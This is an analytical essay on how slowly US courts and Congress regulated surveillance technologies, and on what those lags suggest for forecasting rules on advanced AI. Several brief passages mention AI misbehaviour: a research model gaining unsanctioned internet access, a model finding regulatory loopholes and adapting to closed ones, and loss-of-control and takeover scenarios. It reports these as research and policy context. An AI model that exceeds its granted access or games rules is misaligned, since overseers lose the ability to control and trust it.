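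The procedure goes through the finished lags from shortest to longest. At each one, it counts the methods that had gone at least that long without a warrant rule and calculates the fraction that then got one. Nine methods had gone at least ten years, and one of them, geofence warrants, got a rule at that point, leaving eight-ninths without one. Eight methods had gone at least 25 years, and one of them, phone location records, then got a rule, so the share without one fell to seven-eighths of eight-ninths, or 78 percent.

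| Years since first use | Methods that had lasted this long | Methods that then got a warrant rule | Estimated share still without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 89% |
| 25 | 8 | 1 | 78% |
| 38 | 4 | 1 | 58% |
| 72 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

After 38 years, more than half of methods would still have no warrant rule. The estimate passes the halfway mark only at 72 years, and only because of a single case, the police wiretap. The median is therefore more than 38 years, but how much more is unknown. Averaging only the finished cases would give a figure at least six years too low.

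For the first national rule, the medians stay at 14 years from first use and seven years from exposure under the same procedure, because only two of those cases are open and both are recent.

The method assumes that an open case is about as likely to end as any other case of the same age. Pen registers and beepers on public roads will probably take longer than a typical case of that age, because the Supreme Court has considered both and refused to restrict them.

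### Why some lags were longer

Secrecy accounts for about half of the wait for a first rule. In the eight cases where exposure came before the rule, 71 of the 147 years between first use and the rule passed before the practice was widely known. For the four warrant rules, which are stronger, the figure was 45 of 145 years, so most of that wait came after the public could have known about the method.

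The individual targets of a surveillance method can remain secret after the method becomes well known. Lieberfeld and Richards (2023) argue in *Fourth Amendment Notice in the Cloud* that federal statutes on digital searches threaten the right to notice of a search, which they say has ancient origins, and that reform is long overdue. Pen registers fit their argument well because nobody has to tell the customer about one, and the law has required the same certificate of relevance for 40 years.

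Exposure helps most when people are paying attention. Hochman, whose book *The Listeners* surveys American attitudes to wiretapping from the telegraph to the war on drugs, told Publishers Weekly that moments of alarm alternate with long periods of complacency, during which intrusions grow. The record partly supports this. Congress passed a law within three years of each of the Church Committee's investigation, the 2005 story on warrantless wiretaps and the Snowden leak, but the New York scandal of 1916 led to no lasting federal law for 18 years.

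Alarm about something other than surveillance can produce a surveillance law. Hochman attributes Title III to a racialized panic over crime after the upheavals in Newark and Detroit in 1967, and says that John McClellan, a Southern Democrat known for opposing integration, wrote it. The law that follows an alarm can also be narrower than the debate. The Congressional Research Service says the Snowden leaks helped reopen the argument over the third-party doctrine, and some members of Congress then proposed requiring a warrant for records that companies hold. Congress passed a much narrower law in 2015.

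Reliance on criminal defendants slows the courts in particular. Congress wrote five of the nine first rules, a median of three years after exposure. The Supreme Court wrote the other four, a median of ten years after. The Court must wait for a suitable defendant, who may gain nothing by winning. Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, points out that *Davis v. United States* (2011) made this worse. The Court held that prosecutors may use evidence from a search that followed binding precedent, even if a court later overturns that precedent. It left open a possible exception for defendants who persuade the Supreme Court to overrule its own precedent.

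Timothy Carpenter's half-brother, who was convicted in the same robberies and sentenced to 14 years, did not join Carpenter's petition to the Supreme Court, which shows how weak the incentive can be. Caminker doubted that a victory would help either man, because the police had followed a statute in good faith and prosecutors could argue that other evidence proved the same facts. Carpenter went ahead anyway, as Chatrie did later, so *Davis* has not stopped defendants from bringing cases about new technology. It should discourage challenges to pen registers and beepers more, because a defendant would first have to persuade the Supreme Court to overrule its own decision.

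Those early decisions coincide with the longest lags in the table. *Olmstead* blocked a warrant rule for wiretaps for 39 years. *Knotts* stood for 29 years before the Court restricted any tracking on public roads, and *Smith v. Maryland* has exempted pen registers from a warrant rule for 47 years. Lower courts later extended *Knotts* to GPS trackers and *Smith v. Maryland* to phone location records and bulk call records. The geofence warrant was the only method that got a warrant rule within ten years, and the only one for which the Court already had a favorable precedent on very similar data.

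An expiry date works in the other direction, because the people who want the power lose it if Congress does nothing. Both of the shortest waits for a statute after exposure, three years for the NSA's wiretaps and two for bulk call records, involved a law that was about to expire. But a deadline only forces Congress to return to the subject. Guariglia (2026) complained in *The 702 Ultimatum* that Congress had spent months postponing Section 702's expiry in the hope of a consensus. Congress then let the law lapse without agreeing on a warrant rule.

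The lapse also created less pressure than a deadline suggests. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that, according to the government, more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 information, but that companies still had to hand over data under the court's existing approval. Supporters of renewal could therefore wait. A sunset puts more pressure on an agency when the power stops on the day the law expires, as happened for about a day in 2015 with the authority for bulk call records.

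These causes act together, and eleven cases are too few to separate their effects. GPS trackers were secret for almost no time, but the law still took 14 years to catch up because *Knotts* was an unfavorable precedent. Bulk call records also faced an unfavorable precedent, but proof of the program and an expiry date led Congress to pass a statute within two years. Congress seems to act when it has both proof and a deadline, while the Court moves sooner when an earlier ruling has already settled part of the question.

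### Whether a long lag is a failure

Some privacy scholars call this history the lag problem. They argue that the Fourth Amendment has protected people against the state, but that the law's understanding of privacy has always trailed technology somewhat. They think courts should close the gap by asking what civil liberties require, and treat the third-party doctrine as a limited exception.

The table supports this claim for warrant rules, though "somewhat" seems too mild. No method in the table had a warrant rule until officials had used it for at least ten years. Among weaker rules, the 1994 clause on phone location is an exception, because it came 11 years before magistrates made the practice widely known. A greater difficulty is that calling these delays "lags" presumes there is a rule the law ought to reach. If people disagree about whether police should need a warrant to see dialed numbers,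 the 62 years since the first documented pen register partly reflect that disagreement.

Kerr reads much of the same history as a success. He argues that the Supreme Court adjusts the Fourth Amendment to restore an earlier balance between police and suspects. The Court tightens the rules when a new tool makes evidence much easier to get and loosens them when criminals gain the advantage. He measures that balance from an imaginary "Year Zero", before either side had any tools, when officers could watch people in public but needed legal authority to force their way into a house.

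Kerr applies this to the telephone. Before telephones, police could watch a criminal travel to a meeting, but they needed a warrant to listen to a conversation behind closed doors. A phone call replaces both the journey and the conversation. *Katz* protects what the caller says, as the closed doors did, and *Smith v. Maryland* lets police record the dialed number without a warrant, just as they could watch the journey. By this reasoning, it does not matter that most callers believe their dialed numbers are private, because police can learn about as much as they could before telephones.

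If he is right, some of the cases the table lists as open are settled. The Court considered pen registers in 1979, found the old balance intact and had no reason to revisit them. A fairer measure for his theory is the time from a method's first use until the Supreme Court first decided, either way, whether the Fourth Amendment restricted it. The Court has decided this for seven methods, after 33, 32, 15, 8, 25, 14 and 10 years, in the order of the table. The median is 15 years, compared with 38 or more for a warrant rule. So the Court is slow to decide, but much of the longer lag comes from decisions that critics dislike.

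It is hard to tell from the theory which balance courts should restore. A pen register on one suspect's phone may resemble an officer watching a street. An archive of a whole country's calls does not resemble anything police could do before telephones, although government lawyers defended it with the same precedent. Critics also argue that the theory does not fit all the cases. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court required police to get a warrant before aiming a heat sensor at a house, "at least" while the public did not generally use such devices. That exception lets police see more without a warrant as the devices become common, and a court trying to preserve the old balance should have hesitated to create it. Kerr notes that heat sensors now sell as thermometers for about $50, so the warrant requirement may no longer apply.

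Kerr's reply to a critic, *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment*, says the theory explains much of today's Fourth Amendment law, which leaves room for cases that don't fit. He later expanded the theory into a book. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* reports that he traces the approach to the late nineteenth century and finds it among justices with opposing philosophies.

Kerr also thinks courts usually do well to wait. Judges cannot restore a balance until they know how far a technology has upset it, and people keep changing how they use a new device. In 1920 only about a third of American homes had a telephone, and most of those shared a line with other families. Kerr therefore thinks the Court made a mistake in *Olmstead* by ruling too soon. Without that 1928 decision, he believes, it would probably have reached the result in *Katz* well before 1967. Justice Anthony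 Kennedy also urged caution in 2010, when the Court avoided a general ruling on the privacy of text messages. Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed, calling changing times "a feeble excuse for disregard of duty".

*Olmstead* is a weak example of a court ruling too soon, because the decision came 33 years after New York's police began tapping phones. The telephone was still changing in 1928, but police wiretapping was already an old practice. If 33 years is too soon, the Court should have stayed out of every case in the table that began after 1993, including GPS trackers and geofence warrants. Kerr can answer that the age of the device matters more than the age of the police method. By that standard *Chatrie* was not premature, since the Supreme Court noted that 91 percent of Americans owned a smartphone by then, up from 56 percent in 2013. But judges who wait for people's habits to settle leave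 everyone unprotected in the meantime, and police may have stopped using the method by the time the judges rule.

Kerr responds that Congress is more likely to act while judges stay out. The table gives this claim some support. In the five cases where Congress wrote the first rule, the Court had either declined to restrict the method, as with wiretaps and pen registers, or not yet ruled on it. But Congress does not always act when the Court has not ruled. It set no rule for GPS trackers in the 14 years before *Jones* and has set none for purchased location data in nine years. Congress has also legislated after protective rulings, passing Title III within months of *Katz* and FISA within six years of *Keith*.

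Simmons (2007), in *Why 2007 is Not Like 1984*, questions whether there was a loss of privacy to correct. He argues that over the previous 150 years new technologies had mostly increased privacy, and that much government surveillance was an attempt to recover what police had lost. He imagines two people, Sally and Harry, who want to talk privately. In the early 1800s neighbors could see Harry enter Sally's house, and a letter between them showed both names. In 1950 they could telephone, although an operator or another household on the line might listen in. By 2007 they could use cell phones, anonymous email accounts and cheap encryption.

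Simmons sorts surveillance tools into those that do something previously impossible, those that do old work more efficiently, and those that respond to privacy-enhancing technology. Wiretaps and pen registers, which account for the three longest waits for a first rule, belong mostly to the third group. If Simmons is right, the longest lags did less harm than they seem to, because police were regaining access they had once had. His argument still applies to encryption, which defeats many wiretaps today.

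Simmons's argument works less well for location. GPS trackers made tailing people far cheaper, and phone records and geofences let police look back at journeys nobody had thought to watch. No earlier technology had hidden those journeys from police. Since Simmons wrote, smartphones have also turned many of the private devices he praised into sources of evidence. People can encrypt their messages, but their phones may record where they are every few minutes.

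*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) gives the strongest warning against regulating early. Dickinson argues that people marvelled at the printing press, the elevator and comic books, then came to fear them and then regulated them. Lawmakers cannot predict how a technology will develop, so early rules may lock in its first designs. Large companies can also shape or survive rules that ruin smaller ones. Dickinson's example is Bluesky, a small network that stopped operating in Mississippi after the state required social media companies to verify users' ages. He would rely mainly on general law, such as compensation for harm, contracts and criminal penalties, and keep new rules rare, modest and general.

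The surveillance record closely fits one part of his case. The 1986 Act defined a pen register by the numbers dialed on a telephone line, and Congress had to rewrite the definition 15 years later to fit the internet. The Act also had no specific rule for how police could get a cell phone's location, and lawyers argued for years about which of its rules applied. A rule that restricted access to a kind of information, whatever device produced it, would have lasted longer.

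The main costs he describes apply less well here, because limits on surveillance chiefly restrain police and intelligence agencies, not inventors. The requirement to get a warrant before tapping a phone did not stop anyone from starting a phone company. The nearest example of a surveillance law shaping a product is the 1994 Act, which built surveillance into phone networks rather than limiting it. The Act made phone companies keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps.

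General law has also been slow to catch up. The Fourth Amendment is general enough for Dickinson, yet the Court took between eight and 33 years to apply it to new methods. Ordinary lawsuits against secret programs did no better. Courts dismissed challenges to the NSA's warrantless wiretaps and to Section 702 because the plaintiffs lacked proof. Dickinson's remedies depend on people knowing they have been harmed, and most people under secret surveillance do not know.

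## What the lags imply for forecasting responses to advanced AI

The surveillance cases give forecasters a base rate, a starting estimate drawn from how similar cases turned out. Converting a lag into a probability requires one assumption and some simple algebra.

### From a lag to a probability

Assume that a method without a rule has the same chance, p, of getting one in any year. The chance that it still has none after t years is (1 − p)^t. The median lag, m, is the time by which half of such methods would have a rule, so (1 − p)^m = 0.5. Combining the two equations removes p:

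Chance of a rule within t years = 1 − 0.5^(t/m)

| Median lag (m) | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 9% | 26% | 39% | 63% |
| 14 years | 5% | 14% | 22% | 39% |
| 27 years | 3% | 7% | 12% | 23% |
| 38 years | 2% | 5% | 9% | 17% |

The 7-year row uses the median wait for a first national rule counted from exposure, and the 14-year row uses the median counted from first use. The 27-year row is about the slowest pace consistent with the first-rule cases after allowing for chance. The median wait for a warrant rule is more than 38 years, so the last row gives upper limits.

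The assumption of a constant chance fits the record fairly well. Of the nine methods that officials first used at least ten years ago, four (44 percent) got a first rule within ten years, compared with the 39 percent the formula predicts. Of the eight methods from 2001 or earlier, six (75 percent) got one within 25 years, compared with a predicted 71 percent. The formula does worse for quick responses after a scandal. Three of nine methods (33 percent) got a rule within three years of exposure, compared with a predicted 26 percent.

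If the chance of a rule is the same every year, the time a method has already gone without one doesn't affect its chance of getting one soon. Purchased location data has gone nine years without a rule, but with a median lag of 14 years, its chance of getting one in the next three is still only 14 percent. Forecasters should adjust this kind of estimate for what they know about the case. The House passed a ban on these purchases in 2024, which is a reason to raise the estimate. The estimate for a warrant rule on pen registers should be lower because the Supreme Court declined to require one in 1979.

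### Nine rules in 159 years of waiting

Nine cases are too few to estimate the median lag precisely. The eleven methods went a combined 159 years without a first rule, counting open cases to December 2026, and nine rules arrived in that time, or about one for every 18 years of waiting. If rules arrive at random, then by the usual statistical standard a count of nine makes any true average from four to 17 over such a period plausible. The median lag could then be anywhere from about six to 27 years, and the chance of a rule within three years could be from 7 to 28 percent.

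There is even less data on warrant rules. Four arrived in 347 years of waiting, which gives about a 3 percent chance of one arriving within three years, with a plausible range of 1 to 8 percent.

These ranges are still too narrow, because the calculation treats the cases as independent. *Smith v. Maryland* affected pen registers, phone location records and bulk call records, so those three cases count as closer to one and a half independent ones. The sample also comes from one country and one kind of technology, and leaves out methods that are still secret. A forecaster can fairly say that a new rule within three years is unlikely, but cannot tell from this record whether the chance is one in four or one in fourteen.

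### AI forecasts measured in months

Forecasts of AI progress now cover much shorter periods than these institutional lags. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published the latest estimates of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

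The AI Futures Project's main evidence comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (凤凰网, 2026). It estimated that a combined test score for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of the extra speed. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which is how the AI Futures Project gets its estimate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help.

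The 80 percent is a guess, and METR's estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR also concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence. The forecasters' own record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed. Three months later, the one who expected the fastest progress had moved the date by which he gave even odds of a superhuman researcher forward by at least a year.

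With about 13 months left before 2028, the formula gives a 5 percent chance of a first national rule on any one problem by then if the median lag is 14 years, and 10 percent if it is 7 years. If the two forecasts were independent, the chance of expert-level AI arriving before 2028 without such a rule would be between 31 and 62 percent. Almost all of that spread comes from the AI forecast, because halving the median lag changes the result by only a few points.

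The forecasts are not independent, though. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody slows development much, but a rule could slow it. A frightening advance would also make lawmakers more likely to act. Multiplying the forecasts is useful mainly for showing where better information would help most.

AI could advance considerably while lawmakers deliberate. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on eight open-ended research problems. The models chose the experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them. The study compared the computing time each model needed with that of the best human attempt on each problem, from a pool of 24 experts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts and cost about a thirtieth as much. This efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025 (95 percent interval: 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14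 months before.

Doubling every three months means a 16-fold gain in a year. However, the models' final scores, which don't account for how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The difference matters to lawmakers because a definition of a dangerous AI model could go out of date before the law containing it takes effect, whereas the 1986 definition of a pen register lasted 15 years.

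### A pessimistic estimate from 2013

People worried about AI were reasoning from regulatory lags long before these forecasts. Informal notes from June 2013 looked at computer hacking and high-frequency trading and concluded that governments respond on the timescale of political cycles, so AI might "take off" (improve very rapidly to far beyond human ability) over five years or more without meaningful political control, especially if it avoided obvious mistakes.

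In the hacking example, people discovered in the mid-1960s how to make free telephone calls with homemade tone devices. Congress passed its main computer crime law about twenty years later, and large-scale prosecutions began only around 1990. High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, became possible in 1998, and the United States still had no statute on it in 2013.

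In the trading example, regulators took 12 years to respond if the count starts with the technology, but five weeks if it starts with the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. On June 10 the Securities and Exchange Commission published rules that halted trading for five minutes in any covered share whose price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cites these rules as an example of society regulating a new danger when it appears.

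The Wright brothers flew in 1903, Britain regulated flying in 1920, and Congress followed in 1926. Aviation's own leaders urged Congress to act because they thought passengers would not trust an unregulated industry. Police and prosecutors also stood to gain from regulation, and wanted Title III because it let them use wiretap evidence in court.

The surveillance record suggests that the 2013 conclusion is possible. If the median lag is 14 years, a new method has a 78 percent chance of reaching its fifth year without a national rule. If the median is seven years, the chance is 61 percent. But the notes relied on a handful of examples, and the conclusion depends heavily on AI making no obvious mistakes. The Flash Crash rules took only weeks because the crash was so visible.

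### Which AI problems resemble surveillance

The surveillance base rate suits some AI problems much better than others.

| AI problem | What it shares with surveillance | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Government use of AI against citizens | Officials use the method, write the rules and keep targets in the dark | Agencies depend on a few private suppliers, which can refuse |
| Private misuse, such as fraud, hacking or fake sexual images | New tools make old offenses cheap | Victims notice, and the state wants to stop the user |
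| Loss of control, in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions and people cannot stop them | A few organizations work in private, and governments want the capability | Nobody may be able to correct the first serious failure |

Advanced AI most closely resembles earlier surveillance technologies when the state uses it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a supplier can object, but another supplier was ready to take its place the same day. Forecasts of when a federal rule will limit AI analysis of Americans' data should start from the surveillance lags and allow much more time for a warrant rule than for a first rule.

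The surveillance lags probably overstate how long the law will take to respond to private misuse of AI, because legislators have no reason to protect the offender. They may also overstate how much a new rule would help. Police have to follow the law if they want to use evidence in court, but a thief who uses AI to write fraudulent emails is already breaking it.

Loss of control of AI only partly fits the surveillance record. Companies hold the evidence, much as sealed court files held the evidence of location tracking, and METR's deletions show that even an outside investigator may be unable to publish important findings. Criminal defendants eventually brought most surveillance methods before a judge, but there is no defendant to object when a model speeds up research inside a company. Governments that see AI as a source of military or economic strength also have reasons to delay rules. On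 the other hand, hardly anyone benefits from losing control of an AI system, whereas some police forces benefited from unregulated wiretaps.

### A European ban in eleven months

The best evidence of a faster response is the European Union's ban on "nudification" tools, which use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added image editing to its chatbot Grok, and within days users were making realistic sexualized pictures of women and girls. The nonprofit AI Forensics estimated that they made at least 6,700 sexual images on January 5 and 6, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026).

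The table's dates come mainly from that article, from Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) and from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2025 | The European Commission proposes a bill to simplify the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI |
| Late December 2025 | xAI releases Grok's image editing |
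| March 10, 2026 | EU governments add a ban to their version of the bill |
| March 11, 2026 | The main groups in the European Parliament agree to a ban, and the Commission confirms that existing law does not contain one |
| May 7, 2026 | Parliament and governments agree on a joint text |
| June 16, 2026 | Parliament gives its final approval |
| July 27, 2026 | The law enters into force |
| December 2, 2026 | The ban starts to apply |

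The law came seven months after the scandal, and the ban took effect eleven months after it. No surveillance method in the United States got its first rule so soon after exposure. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

Several conditions made this possible. The victims could see what users had done to them, and no government wanted to keep the tools. The bill was already before the legislature for other reasons, so supporters did not need to start a new one. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* reports that the last round of talks took nine hours. France and Spain led the push, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole bill unless it contained the ban. The threat gave them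 the same kind of leverage that an expiry date gives critics of Section 702.

The lag is longer if counted from an earlier date. Bernardi and colleagues had already cited reports from 2023 of sexual deepfakes made with openly available models, and counted from then, Europe took about three years to respond. The scandal prompted action within ten weeks, after the Commission had missed an August 2025 deadline for its own review of which AI practices to prohibit.

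In the same law, the EU acted quickly against a narrow, visible harm but delayed broader precautions. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, obligations on high-risk AI systems will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Nobody yet knows how well the ban works. It exempts tools with adequate safeguards, and in January users could still get around xAI's limits on Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that the Commission is already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how such apps reach users through their platforms.

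### Promises and rules

In the United States, the fastest responses to advanced AI have been voluntary. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. On December 3, Reuters reported that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Companies acting alone have moved even faster. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

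A voluntary commitment can come within days because it needs no vote, but the company or agency that made it can withdraw it just as easily. The Justice Department dropped its own 1928 ban on wiretapping within three years, and Google could still reverse the storage change that ended geofence warrants for its Location History.

Forecasters should therefore record a promise and a binding rule as separate events. Under the scheme used for surveillance, the accord would not count as a first national rule, because it is neither a statute nor a Supreme Court decision. It could still shorten the lag, since auditors who find something alarming would supply proof and lawmakers could copy standards that companies already meet. It could also lengthen the lag if legislators decide that the problem is under control.

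Binding rules may also become ineffective sooner. Wei Liu and colleagues placed a small language model in simulated settings governed by past regulations, many of whose loopholes lawmakers had since closed. Without being told to look for loopholes, the model found about 61 percent of the known ones. When the researchers closed them, it adapted its strategies to the new wording. Regulators can use the same technology to test draft rules before publishing them, but companies tend to adopt new tools sooner than legislatures do.

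### Using the time before a capability spreads

Most defenses against misuse do not need a new statute. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, notes that the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls quickly. The first model able to help a novice attack a power grid may need an enormous computing cluster, but within a couple of years a similar one may run on a good gaming computer. A government that tries to keep everyone from getting that capability must monitor a growing number of people, with declining success.

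She proposes treating the interval as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which the leading developers' models show what criminals will soon be able to do. Hospitals and power companies could improve their security during that time, and governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of the most capable models, and researchers can lengthen it by learning to predict dangerous capabilities earlier, for example by testing whether a model helps novices with laboratory work.

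The buffer cannot depend mainly on legislation, because the lag formula, with a median of seven years, gives only an 18 percent chance of a first national rule within a two-year buffer and about 2 percent within a three-month one. Kapoor and Narayanan think the gap between the best models and publicly available ones is a few months at most, so the three-month buffer may be more realistic for many capabilities. Money, stockpiles and plans would have to be ready before the buffer begins.

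Toner acknowledges that the idea has limits. If AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive together, she does not "particularly like our chances". A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much more dangerous, leaving no buffer. She does not offer the idea as an answer to loss of control, because people have long dealt with criminals who have better tools but have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

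### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor build a broader policy on a similar idea. They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings and work around the motors. New AI methods can appear suddenly, but companies must still turn them into products, and people must learn to use them. Where mistakes are dangerous, caution slows adoption further. If this is right, institutions have about as long to adapt as they had with earlier technologies, and a lag of 14 years matters less.

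In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend addressing the risks through resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A control on who may have a technology is a single barrier, and one cheaper way of training models could break it. When worms first spread across the internet, software makers paid people who reported flaws, tested their code automatically and issued repairs faster, and nobody restricted access to computers. Programs that find security flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders made them standard tools.

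In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepts that AI has so far affected jobs like an ordinary technology, but thinks its risks are different because it can develop dangerous abilities that its developers did not expect. For him, this justifies extraordinary measures, such as barring companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such powers tend to grow. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, and encryption later became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan are more comfortable with voluntary testing before release, which gives defenders time.

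Their explanation of why governments have not invested in resilience is also the best argument against relying on it. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and they concede that the federal government is bad at all three, whereas the president can restrict a company by acting alone. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their follow-up clarifying the original essay, says that policymakers will have to react nimbly to effects that nobody can foresee. In the surveillance record, institutions rarely reacted nimbly. But much of the work could go ahead without Congress, because hospitals, software companies and state governments can improve their own defenses.

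The argument that AI will take decades to spread is weaker for AI that companies use in their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so faster progress in methods does not worry them much. The AI Futures Project is most worried about companies using AI for their own research before selling it. Those companies have little left to adopt, and METR's estimate suggests that the effect is already measurable at one of them. Operators of a power plant may take twenty years to trust an AI system that helped design its own successor within a year. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market in 2035, but thinks the larger question is how far AI will change what it means to be human.

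### Harms that cannot be undone

A society can rely on resilience or tolerate long lags only if somebody is left to recover. Seventy-two years after New York's police began tapping telephones, the Supreme Court was still functioning and could require a warrant. The ruling did little for the people whom police had listened to in the meantime, but the institutions that could correct the mistake had survived it.

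*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes disasters of that kind from permanent ones, which include human extinction, a collapse from which civilization cannot recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. It also argues that a permanent loss need not begin with a disaster. People might gradually hand decisions to AI systems until they no longer have a realistic way to take them back. The paper cautions that proof of serious disruption does not prove that extinction would follow. Each step toward such an outcome needs its own support.

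Bernardi and colleagues distinguish adaptation that reacts to harm from adaptation that anticipates it, and only anticipatory adaptation helps when a loss is permanent. Which lag a forecaster should use therefore depends on whether the harm can be reversed. If the public first learns of a danger from a disaster, a rule that comes seven years after exposure is too late to prevent it. Among the eleven surveillance methods, only phone location records had a national rule before the practice became widely known.

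Institutions have one advantage with AI, because researchers, company executives and politicians are discussing its dangers openly, whereas the NSA's programs were secret. But most warnings about loss of control are closer to the disputed 2006 newspaper report on the NSA's call records, which led to no law, than to the proof in the court order leaked in 2013. A forecaster who thinks a permanent loss of control is a real possibility should give more weight to the slow responses in the table, and a policymaker should give more weight to measures that do not wait for proof.

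### What to watch

Proof should change an estimate of how soon institutions will respond more than anything else. A third of the surveillance methods got a rule within three years of exposure, compared with the 14 percent that the median lag from first use suggests. For AI, proof might come from an auditor under the White House accord, a leaked internal report, or a METR investigation, if the company lets METR publish the evidence. More open letters and warnings should change the estimate much less.

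A proposal's chances also depend on whether a bill is already moving or an existing law is about to expire. The EU added its nudification ban to a bill already in progress, and expiry dates forced Congress to return to call records and Section 702. A proposal without such a bill or deadline should get the lower figures. In the United States, the development to watch after January 31 is whether any statute attaches penalties to the standards for internal controls. In Europe, it is whether the Commission imposes a first fine under the nudification ban and whether the high-risk duties keep their new dates.

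Estimates of the lag should be longer if agencies come to rely on an AI system, because their lawyers and managers will defend it, as they defended wiretaps and Section 702. Estimates should also be longer if a court rules early that a practice needs no restriction, since such a ruling can delay a strong rule by decades, as *Olmstead* and *Smith v. Maryland* did.

Forecasters need to track the speed of AI as closely as the speed of the law. Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of the next models will show whether the three-month doubling continues, and METR could repeat its study at other companies. The time between the best closed models and comparable open ones measures how long Toner's buffers last. If no superhuman AI researcher has appeared by the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, institutions have more time than the AI Futures Project expected.
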